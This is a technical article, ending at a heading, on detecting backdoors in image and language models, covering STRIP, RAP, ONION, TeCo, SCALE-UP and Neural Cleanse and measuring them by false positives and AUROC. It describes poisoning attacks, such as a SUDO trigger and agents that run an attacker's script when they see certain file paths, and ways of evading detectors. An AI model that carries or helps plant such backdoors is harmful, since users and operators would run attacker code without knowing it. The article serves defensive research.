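# Detecting backdoors while a model runs: internal activations compared with outputs

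## What is a backdoor, and what can a detector see while the model runs?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into the model and that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is called the payload. An input that contains the trigger is a triggered input, and any other input is a clean input. On clean inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like a model without a backdoor, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor because the tester would have to find the trigger by chance. Much of the literature uses the word "trojan" instead. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists "trojan" as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern" in its glossary of attacks on machine learning.

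The standard image example of a backdoor involves road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a US traffic-sign network that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That backdoor worked only on stop signs, but others work on any sign. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 43 types of traffic sign so that one patch made it assign any sign to the same class every time.

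A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the trigger for its backdoor can be a string in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that continued ordinary text fluently but switched to random words when the prompt ended with the tag "SUDO" in angle brackets.

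Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, another well-known way of fooling a neural network. As Wang, Yao and colleagues explained in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an adversarial example is a change crafted for one particular image and can fool a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary inputs, but only because someone altered the model.

Triggers can be more complex than patches and tags. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that range from a misspelt word to a sentence structure, a Shakespearean style or a sequence of turns in a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the input. The payload appears once a conversation passes a set number of tokens, so no word in it need look odd. In *Agentic Backdoors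 via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the triggers are ordinary file paths that contain a company's name. NIST had described backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. The two 2026 results loosen the requirement on inputs, because a user can now supply the trigger without knowing it.

### Three ways in

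Poisoning part of the training data is the way to plant a backdoor that needs the least access, because the attacker only contributes examples and never touches the model. Other attackers control the training itself, typically because the victim has outsourced it. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or even set the network's parameters by hand. An attacker can also leave training alone and edit the weights, the learned numbers that define a finished model. Wang and colleagues mention someone who modifies a model and posts the "improved" version online, and Zhou and colleagues describe methods that change the weights of particular layers without retraining the whole model. Attackers who control training or edit weights have far more room to shape the backdoor around a known defence than those who only leave text on the web.

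Recent work suggests that data poisoning can plant a backdoor with few documents. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, though, and Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

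Hu and colleagues have since answered part of this, using agents that type commands into a terminal. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then put the models through several stages of clean training. When the trigger was a file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5%. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the corpus was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens and close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant something harmful, but the 92.7% result took about two hundred times as much poison.

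An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on web pages and estimated that an attempt on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus, after accounting for pages without comments, text extraction and quality filters. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to insert 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

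Routine testing would not have caught the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples. On a test of terminal commands, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents got the first token right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned one.

### What the defender has to work with

What a detector can do depends on what the defender can get hold of.

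| The defender has | What it is | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | The reply itself or, for a classifier, the predicted class | Output-based detectors |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gives to each possible next token or class | Output-based detectors |
| Activations | The numbers that the layers compute on the way from input to output | Activation-based detectors |
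| Weights | The learned parameters, the same for every input | Mostly model scans |
| Trusted set | Inputs the defender believes to be clean | Both families, to define normal behaviour |
| Clean reference model | A second model the defender believes to be free of the backdoor | Detectors that compare two models |

A customer who uses a model through a company's interface usually gets the text and sometimes the probabilities. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can also see the activations and weights. In both cases, the defender has to get a trusted set and a reference model from somewhere else, and can't fully verify them. For example, if poisoned text has spread across the web, a reference model trained on the same web text may carry the same backdoor.

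In a simple neural network, each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function. The results are that layer's activations, and the network computes its output from the last layer's activations. A trigger that changes the output must therefore also change the activations, but a defender who does not know the trigger may not be able to recognise that change. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. They did so by comparing average activations on clean and triggered images, and a defender has no triggered images.

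An activation-based detector uses the model's internal activations as evidence. An output-based detector uses only predictions, token probabilities or generated text, though it may first alter the input and measure how the output changes, as STRIP does. *SpecGuard* (2026) is also output-based. It runs a small clean model beside the deployed one and measures how often the two agree on the next tokens. Neural Cleanse searches for a small input change that acts like the trigger. It needs access to the model itself for this search but still judges by predictions.

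Neural Cleanse is a model scan, a test run once before deployment to determine whether a model contains a backdoor. STRIP and SpecGuard are runtime detectors, which check whether each input to a deployed model is activating a backdoor. A scan has to work without a triggered input, while a runtime detector can examine one if it arrives but must flag it before the payload does damage.

Their mistakes also have different consequences. When a scan wrongly flags a clean model, the defender throws away a good model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that examines only the weights. It at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. This result is encouraging, but a scan that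 wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still flag none out of six about one time in eight.

### Detection rate, false positives and AUROC

A typical runtime detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The attack success rate measures the attack itself, as the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears.

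Some papers name the errors differently. In STRIP, a "false rejection" is a false positive (a clean input that the detector flags), and a "false acceptance" is a miss (a triggered input that it lets through). A false acceptance rate of 1% therefore means a detection rate of 99%.

A defender who has never seen the trigger can set the threshold using clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues scored a trusted set of clean inputs, decided what false positive rate they would accept, and put the threshold at the matching point of the distribution. Other runtime detectors can do the same. The chosen false positive rate holds as long as real traffic resembles the trusted set. The detection rate follows from that choice, but a defender in the field can't measure it because, unlike researchers, they didn't plant the backdoor themselves.

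Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) prefers it to the false positive rate at 95% detection, arguing that it is hard in practice to set a threshold that yields exactly 95%. That is reasonable for the paper's task of cleaning a training set, where losing some good data does limited harm. But a runtime detector needs a specific threshold, and no operator would choose most of the thresholds included in the AUROC.

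The two measures can differ widely. SpecGuard's AUROC on single queries looks close to perfect, at between 0.929 and 0.974 across four attacks, but at a 95% detection rate it flags between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean queries. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a more extreme case among detectors that read a model's internals to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). For one family of attacks on the model Mistral, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which examples were in the detector's reference set, while the overall AUROC stayed relatively stable. Although jailbreaks are not backdoors, an activation-based backdoor detector that relies on a small trusted set could fail in the same way, and this would be hard to see from its AUROC.

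### Ten triggered inputs in a million

Suppose a service handles a million inputs and ten of them contain the trigger. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will catch 9.5 of the ten on average, but it will also flag about 10,000 clean inputs. Slightly under one in a thousand of its alarms will be genuine.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% catches only half an input more on average, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth removes 9,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits them. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the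 Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may be unattainable in some cases.

Detection at a 1% false positive rate is a lenient test, since it allows 10,000 false alarms per million clean inputs, and a detector that does poorly on it has little prospect in heavy traffic. At SpecGuard's operating points, the same million inputs would produce between 33,000 and 97,000 false alarms. *SpecGuard* calls this burden manageable, but that depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to read every flagged conversation, even 10,000 is too many for most teams. If the alarm only sends the input to a slower second test, or to a different model for an answer, an operator could accept a false positive rate of several per cent. The experiments are also too small to show how a detector would perform at the lower rates that matter most. SpecGuard's figures come from 300 pairs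 of prompts, so a single false alarm counts as 0.33%, and the test cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in 100,000.

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption that suits a trigger only the attacker knows and rarely uses. The file-path trigger, however, might appear in a large share of requests on the machines of the company named in the path. False alarms would then be a small share of all alarms, but a trusted set gathered on those machines would be full of triggered inputs, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

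## How does altering an input reveal a trigger?

A trigger that works on any input has to outweigh everything else in that input. This makes the attack reliable, but it also lets a defender test for it. If the defender changes most of an input and the prediction stays the same, the prediction may depend on only a small part of the input.

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured how completely a trigger can override the rest of a text. They built a backdoor into a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, so that the word "cf" made it answer "positive". The trigger worked on 99.99% of ordinary reviews and on 99.56% of texts made of random words.

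### STRIP step by step

STRIP applies this idea to images. For each incoming image, the defender

1. draws N images at random from a trusted set;
2. blends each of them with the incoming image, so that both show through;
3. runs all N blends through the model and records the probability of every class;
4. computes the Shannon entropy of each blend's probabilities and averages the N values;
5. flags the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

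Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. If the model gives class i the probability yᵢ, the entropy is −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, in bits. A prediction split 50/50 between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 99/1 has about 0.08. The maximum for ten classes is about 3.3 bits.

Gao and colleagues illustrated the method with handwritten digits. They blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied. Then they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, to the same 8. The model labelled every blend a 7, the backdoor's target class. Blending obscured the 8 but left enough of the square visible to determine the prediction.

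The STRIP paper describes its test as a check on whether the predicted classes vary, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend taken alone. If a model confidently called one blend a 5 and the next a 3, the average entropy would be close to zero, and STRIP would flag the input although the prediction had changed. The method therefore relies on the model being unsure about blends of clean images. It was unsure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where clean images averaged 0.97 bits in one test. On the MNIST digits the average was only about 0.19, so the model was often fairly confident about a blend of two digits. STRIP also made most of its mistakes on MNIST.

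Gao and colleagues set the threshold by assuming that the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution. In that CIFAR-10 test, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the threshold at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, and they used 0.28. An image scores far below the threshold if its blends all come out at 99/1 and well above it if they come out at 50/50.

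This way of setting the threshold fails at very low false positive rates because the fitted curve extends below zero, and entropy can't be negative. The curve puts about 0.06% of clean images below zero for the CIFAR-10 model and about 0.26% for the traffic-sign model, where the mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.19. A defender who asked for a 0.1% false positive rate on traffic signs would get a negative threshold and never flag anything. Gao and colleagues had this problem on MNIST at a false positive rate of 0.05%. The defender can instead set the threshold from the sorted entropies of real clean images, but a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then requires at least 100,000 clean images.

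### How well STRIP worked in its own tests

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each and setting N to 100. At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. With one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029, and the highest score of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. Even with no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

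On MNIST, STRIP missed 1.85% of the images with the square trigger at the same 1% false positive rate, and 0.75% at a 3% rate. The abstract's overall miss rate of under 1% is true only as an average, which the paper's comparison with other detectors gives as 0.46%. Replacing the small MNIST model with an eight-layer one reduced the misses at 1% to zero, perhaps because a model with more parameters memorises the trigger more firmly. Of ten missed images examined from a small CIFAR-10 model, six were harmless because they no longer produced the payload.

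The trigger's appearance made little difference. With a trigger that was 90% transparent, STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered images at a 0.5% false positive rate. It also caught every image with a faint Hello Kitty picture laid across the whole frame, though narrowly, since the highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035. STRIP also remained effective against ten different triggers aimed at ten different classes.

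The computing time depends on N, the number of blends made from each input. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean images from triggered ones completely. Making and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, on top of 4.6 milliseconds for the ordinary prediction. A defender can choose N without having seen a trigger, by raising it until the spread of scores for clean images stops changing much.

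### When the alteration switches the backdoor off

STRIP depends on the trigger still working after blending. This may not hold for a backdoor that responds to its trigger only on certain source classes. Gao and colleagues built one on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, the two remaining classes. Triggered and clean images still had different distributions of entropy, but a defender would need triggered examples to set the detection threshold. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

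Blending probably makes the test fail. The model has learned to respond to the trigger only when features of a source class are also present, and blending in a ship adds features of a class that isn't a source class. Having seven source classes out of ten also makes this a milder case than having only one, where about nine in ten blends would have mixed in a class on which the trigger does nothing.

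The alteration can also damage the trigger. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 0.989 for STRIP against an ordinary patch, but 0.475 against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and 0.498 against ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image. The last two scores are about as good as guessing, although neither attacker had tried to make the entropies of clean and triggered inputs similar.

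*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP against a backdoor that generates a separate trigger for every image. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and network, STRIP did worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.249 and 0.430, which means that triggered images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. A trigger made for one image presumably stops working once another image covers part of it. In the tenth combination, which used a Swin transformer, the AUROC was 0.944, so the network as well as the type of trigger affects how much blending the backdoor survives.

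### Replacing, adding and removing words

Text can't be blended the way images can, so an edit either leaves a trigger word in place or removes it. The choice of edit therefore matters more for text than for images.

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted STRIP to text and sound as STRIP-ViTA. In each copy of a text, they replaced a random 70% of the words with words from a clean text. They chose the clean text's most distinctive words, those frequent in it and rare elsewhere, to disturb the prediction as much as possible. The entropy test then works as before. For sound, they added another recording to the incoming one.

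With only two classes, many replacement texts belong to the class the model has already predicted, so they do little to change its prediction. Gao, Kim and colleagues therefore drew replacements only from the opposite class. On film reviews, this cut the share of missed triggers from 10.3% to 2.05% at a 3% false positive rate.

The miss rate rose quickly as the allowed false positive rate fell. At a 1% false positive rate, the improved version missed 7.1% of triggered film reviews. It missed 19.6% of triggered consumer complaints with one type of network and 6.1% with another. The abstract reports an average miss rate of 1.1% for text at a 3% false positive rate, but the three results for film reviews and complaints average 1.9%.

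These tests also used long triggers, with seven words spread through each film review and ten through each complaint. If each word has a 70% chance of being replaced, at least one of seven trigger words survives in about 92% of copies, but a single trigger word survives in only 30%. Yang and colleagues found that this affects detection. They inserted one trigger word or sentence per text, which is less conspicuous, and STRIP's miss rate ranged from 1.1% to 87.9% across 15 combinations of attack and dataset, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

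Their own method, RAP, avoids the problem by adding a word and leaving the original text unchanged. The defender first picks a class to protect that an attacker would want the model to choose, such as "not spam". Then the defender takes a rare word and adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, so that adding it to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected class by a moderate amount, for example 0.1. The word should have less effect on a text with the trigger, because the attacker needs the trigger to work whatever text surrounds it. At run time, the defender classifies each text with and without the extra word and flags it if the probability barely falls.

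If the perturbation is too weak, the probability of the protected class barely falls even for clean texts, and if it is too strong, the probability also falls sharply for texts containing the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the embedding on clean texts of the protected class only, with both a lower and an upper limit on the fall in probability. They then set the threshold from the same texts.

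RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 combinations, and 9.67% in the other. It needs just two predictions per text. But the defender needs access to the model's embeddings, so customers of a hosted service can't use it. The defender also has to guess the attacker's target class correctly, or repeat the procedure for every class.

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a second language model, GPT-2, to find out-of-place words without running the suspect model. GPT-2 assigns each text a perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are. ONION computes the perplexity p₀ of the full text, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ without word i. The word's suspicion score is p₀ − pᵢ. The score is high if deleting the word makes the text much more fluent, and ONION removes high-scoring words before passing the text on.

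In one film review, the trigger was the meaningless string "mn". ONION removed it, along with the harmless word "screen". It often removed harmless words, but this did little damage. On average across three datasets, ONION lowered accuracy on clean texts by about one percentage point and the attack success rate by 56 points.

Qi and colleagues then examined 912 triggered film reviews on which the attack had always worked. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of them, and the payload still appeared in 18% of those. In the 222 reviews where the trigger stayed, the payload appeared every time, no matter how many other words ONION had removed. Part of the 18% may be ordinary classification error, since the payload was the wrong one of two labels.

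ONION works poorly against fluent triggers, which contain few unexpected words. In Yang and colleagues' sentiment tests, it missed more than 99% of texts with a natural sentence as the trigger, and between 3.5% and 7.7% of those with a rare word. When the task was detecting offensive posts, it missed between 27% and 56% of texts with a rare-word trigger. GPT-2 also assigns insults a low probability, so ONION deleted them along with the trigger, and the classifier then judged the post inoffensive, as the attacker wanted. A trigger based on text length contains no odd word for ONION to delete.

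Researchers disagree about whether ONION works on long texts. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend IMDB film reviews, because removing one word from a long document barely changes its perplexity. Yet Yang and colleagues found that ONION missed fewer than 8% of rare-word triggers in IMDB reviews, so length alone can't explain the failure. Longer texts do require more computation, since a 200-word review needs 201 perplexity calculations.

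ONION cleans texts but does not classify them as clean or triggered. To compare it with detectors that do, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) gives each text one suspicion score based on how much its perplexity changes when a word is removed.

### Corrupting and brightening images

STRIP needs the class probabilities, and a service may return only the predicted class. Two methods from 2023 work with the class alone.

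TeCo, by Liu and colleagues, damages an image in 15 ways, such as adding noise, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, it records the lowest level at which the prediction changes, or 6 if the prediction never changes. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of the 15 results. With a clean image, the prediction tends to change at similar levels for all kinds of damage. If all the results are 3 or 4, the score is at most about 0.5. A trigger may still work at every level of some kinds of damage but stop working at the lowest level of others. Eight results of 6 and seven of 1 would give a score of about 2.5.

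TeCo can therefore detect a trigger that one alteration destroys, as long as another leaves it intact. TeCo's AUROC was between 0.811 and 0.990 against the image-specific triggers on which STRIP usually did worse than chance. Its average AUROC over seven attacks, five datasets and four types of network was 0.943. But on one CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary patch trigger, STRIP did better, with an AUROC of 0.736 compared with TeCo's 0.682.

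Liu and colleagues say TeCo needs no clean data, but a defender without clean data has no good way to choose the threshold. When they used a threshold of 1 everywhere, only 79% of TeCo's decisions were correct on average. For a convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, only 65% were correct because the fixed threshold was in the wrong place, even though the scores ranked the images almost perfectly (average AUROC 0.969). TeCo is also slow because it needs up to 75 extra predictions per image.

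SCALE-UP, a method by Guo and colleagues, makes five brighter copies of an image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum brightness. Even multiplying by 3 pushes every value above a third of the maximum to the cap, which removes most of the detail in an ordinary photograph. The score is the share of copies that keep the original prediction, and a high score suggests a trigger. In a backdoored model, confidence in the original prediction fell steadily for clean images as the multiplier increased, but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, it fell for both.

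They also proved that a triggered image keeps its target class at any brightness as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. The proof treats the network as a much simpler kind of model, and few attackers could poison half of a training set. The proof therefore helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it for a backdoor planted with a few hundred examples.

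With five brightness levels, the score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a defender can't tune the false positive rate finely. If many clean images keep their prediction at all five levels, no threshold will separate them from triggered ones. Guo and colleagues found that predictions of some classes are much more stable under brightening than others. When they had a few clean images of each class, they used them to correct the score for the predicted class, which reduces this problem.

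| Method | What the defender alters | Sign of a trigger | Extra model runs per input | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blends the image with clean images | Low average entropy | 10 to 100 | Class probabilities, clean images |
| STRIP-ViTA (text) | Replaces 70% of the words | Low average entropy | 20 to 100 | Class probabilities, clean texts |
| RAP | Adds one specially tuned word | Probability barely falls | 1 | Class probabilities, embeddings, clean texts |
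| ONION | Deletes each word in turn | Perplexity drops sharply | None, but one GPT-2 run per word plus one | A second language model, clean texts for tuning |
| TeCo | Applies 15 kinds of damage | Prediction fails at uneven levels | Up to 75 | Predicted class |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplies the pixel values | Prediction stays the same | 5 | Predicted class; a few clean images help |

### Why open-ended text is a poor fit

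Researchers developed all of these tests for classifiers. Zhou and colleagues noted in their 2025 survey that many backdoor defences had been validated only on text classification and that researchers had yet to explore text generation. The entropy test in particular depends on a short, fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have.

A defender could measure the entropy of the next token instead, but entropy is often low without a trigger, such as when a model copies a quotation or completes a standard line of code. Comparing the wording of whole replies can also mislead, because a model may refuse many different harmful requests in almost the same words, and it may give the same correct answer to one question in many different wordings. The defender would have to compare what the replies mean or do, which takes another model or a person.

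The payload may not look constant either. Souly and colleagues' backdoor produced random words, which have high entropy, so a test that flags low entropy would rate those triggered prompts as especially safe. Hu and colleagues' agents had a fixed payload, but one appearance in 32 attempts counted as a success. If the payload appears in only a few attempts, the altered copies will not produce consistent outputs.

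A classifier can still label a film review positive or negative after 70% of its words have been replaced. A request for a computer program is no longer clear after the same edit, so the replies will vary whether or not the original was clean. Gentler edits are less likely to change the reply to a clean prompt, which removes the difference between clean and triggered prompts that the test depends on. ONION avoids this problem because it examines only the prompt, but prompts often contain file paths, names and code that GPT-2 assigns low probability to. If the trigger is a file path, deleting it may stop the backdoor but also remove the file that the user was asking about.

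The computation required is another obstacle. A classifier needs one run per altered copy, but a language model needs one run for every token it writes. Testing twenty altered copies of a prompt, with a 500-token reply to each, would add 10,000 generated tokens to a single answer.

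## Can the trigger be reconstructed from the model?

STRIP and the other input tests can detect a backdoor only once a triggered input arrives. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 model scan by Wang and colleagues, instead searches an image classifier for the trigger before deployment.

The method looks for the smallest single change that makes the model assign every image to a given class. In a clean traffic-sign model, a change that makes the model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign has to cover much of the image. If the model has a backdoor targeting that class, a change the size of the trigger is enough, and attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. The attacker's target class should therefore need a much smaller change than any other class. The defender doesn't know which class that is, so the method tries all of them.

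### One search per class

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying the candidate to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's colour. For each class y, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

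ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives class y a high probability. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how much a small mask matters compared with a successful misclassification. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still classified more than 99% of the images as y.

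Because m and Δ can change by tiny amounts, the defender can use gradient descent. At each step, a computer works out how a slight change in each number in m and Δ would affect the sum, then adjusts them all to lower it. This requires the model's weights.

The searches produce one mask size per class, and the defender checks whether any of them is abnormally small. The defender finds the median mask size, computes how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

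Wang and colleagues' published code includes a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes. The median mask size is 64.47 and the scaled deviation is 13.24. Class 33 has a mask size of 16.12, so its index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. The code flags only class 33. Any mask smaller than about 38 would have crossed the threshold. The 43 searches together take roughly ten minutes.

This outlier test needs more than two classes. With only two, both masks lie equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, no matter how small one mask is. Neural Cleanse in this form could never flag a spam filter with only the labels "spam" and "not spam".

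### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They built four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. One of these models recognised digits, one recognised traffic signs and two recognised faces. The other two, also face models, came from the Trojan Attack's developers, whose method designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly. The triggers in these two models covered 7% of the image.

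All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. Neural Cleanse found the attacker's class every time. It also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face recognition model with 1,283 people, and one in a Trojan Attack model. It was still right that both models had backdoors, but the defender of the face recognition model would have had 24 suspect classes to sort through.

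The threshold of 2 is looser than it looks because the defender applies it to every class. In a normal distribution, about 2.5% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the mask sizes in a clean 43-class model followed that distribution, at least one would cross the threshold in about six models out of ten. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean models, so real mask sizes probably vary less on the low side, but the tests included only five different clean models. A small mask also doesn't prove tampering. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), which describes a later method that minimises the pixel changes directly without a mask, notes that backdoors can also exist naturally.

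The computing time grows with the number of classes. Searching the face model, which has 1,283 classes, one per person, took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by running a short search for every class, then finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. They estimated that a full search of the larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days.

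The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but did not always match the attacker's. In the BadNets models, they appeared in the same place as the original square and looked roughly like it. In one Trojan Attack model, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image and had a size of only 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. The two can differ because the search looks for a small trigger that activates the backdoor, and many triggers may do so.

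### A runtime filter made from the reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues also used the trigger reconstructed by their scan to build a runtime detector that reads activations. Gu and colleagues had needed images containing the real trigger to find the neurons behind their backdoor, whereas Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger instead.

The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they become. A filter then uses the top 1%, which is about five of the 512 neurons in that layer of the digit and traffic-sign models. The filter averages these neurons' activations for each incoming image and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images. In the traffic-sign model, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the reconstructed trigger and 304 for images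 with the original trigger.

At a 5% false positive rate, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the four BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, probably because the reconstructed trigger activated different neurons from the original. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons that each trigger activated most, then divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. This overlap was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack models.

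A reconstructed trigger can therefore reveal that a model is backdoored but still be unreliable for detecting the attacker's own inputs. A 5% false positive rate is high for a service with heavy traffic, and at lower rates the filter missed far more triggered images in the Trojan Attack models.

The defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model, by training it to give the correct label when the trigger is present. One pass over a small training set cut the original trigger's attack success rate to at most 6.7% in all six models, including the Trojan Attack models, where the filter had done worst.

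### Large triggers, many targets and chosen sources

Neural Cleanse looks for one class with an unusually small mask, so an attacker can hide a backdoor by making its mask larger or by giving many classes small masks. Wang and colleagues measured how large the mask must be, or how many classes must have small masks, for the backdoor to escape detection.

| Task | Classes | Largest trigger detected, as a share of the image | Most backdoored classes detected |
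|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 18% | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% | 8 |
| Faces, small set | 65 | Not reported | 24 |
| Faces, large set | 1,283 | 39% | 375 |

A white square trigger that covers a fifth of a traffic sign is easy to see. These limits are less informative about faint triggers spread over the whole image, such as a slight warp, because the mask must be large enough to cover most pixels even if nobody would notice the change.

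When many classes had backdoors, the searches still found a smaller mask for every backdoored traffic-sign class than for any clean class, but the small masks were no longer outliers. A person inspecting the reconstructed triggers could still have recognised them.

When a model has several triggers for the same class, a single search returns only one of them. Wang and colleagues gave a traffic-sign model nine triggers for one class, and they needed three rounds of searching and repair to bring each trigger's success rate below 5%.

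The ordinary search looks for a change that works on images of every class, so it can miss a source-specific trigger, which STRIP also failed to detect. Wang and colleagues adapted the method to search each pair of source and target classes separately, and found a backdoor for one pair of digits. This multiplies the running time by the number of classes. For the face model with 1,283 people, a search that took 5.2 hours would take about nine months on the same graphics card. They suggested a faster way to divide up the pairs but left its evaluation to later work.

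### Why language models need another search

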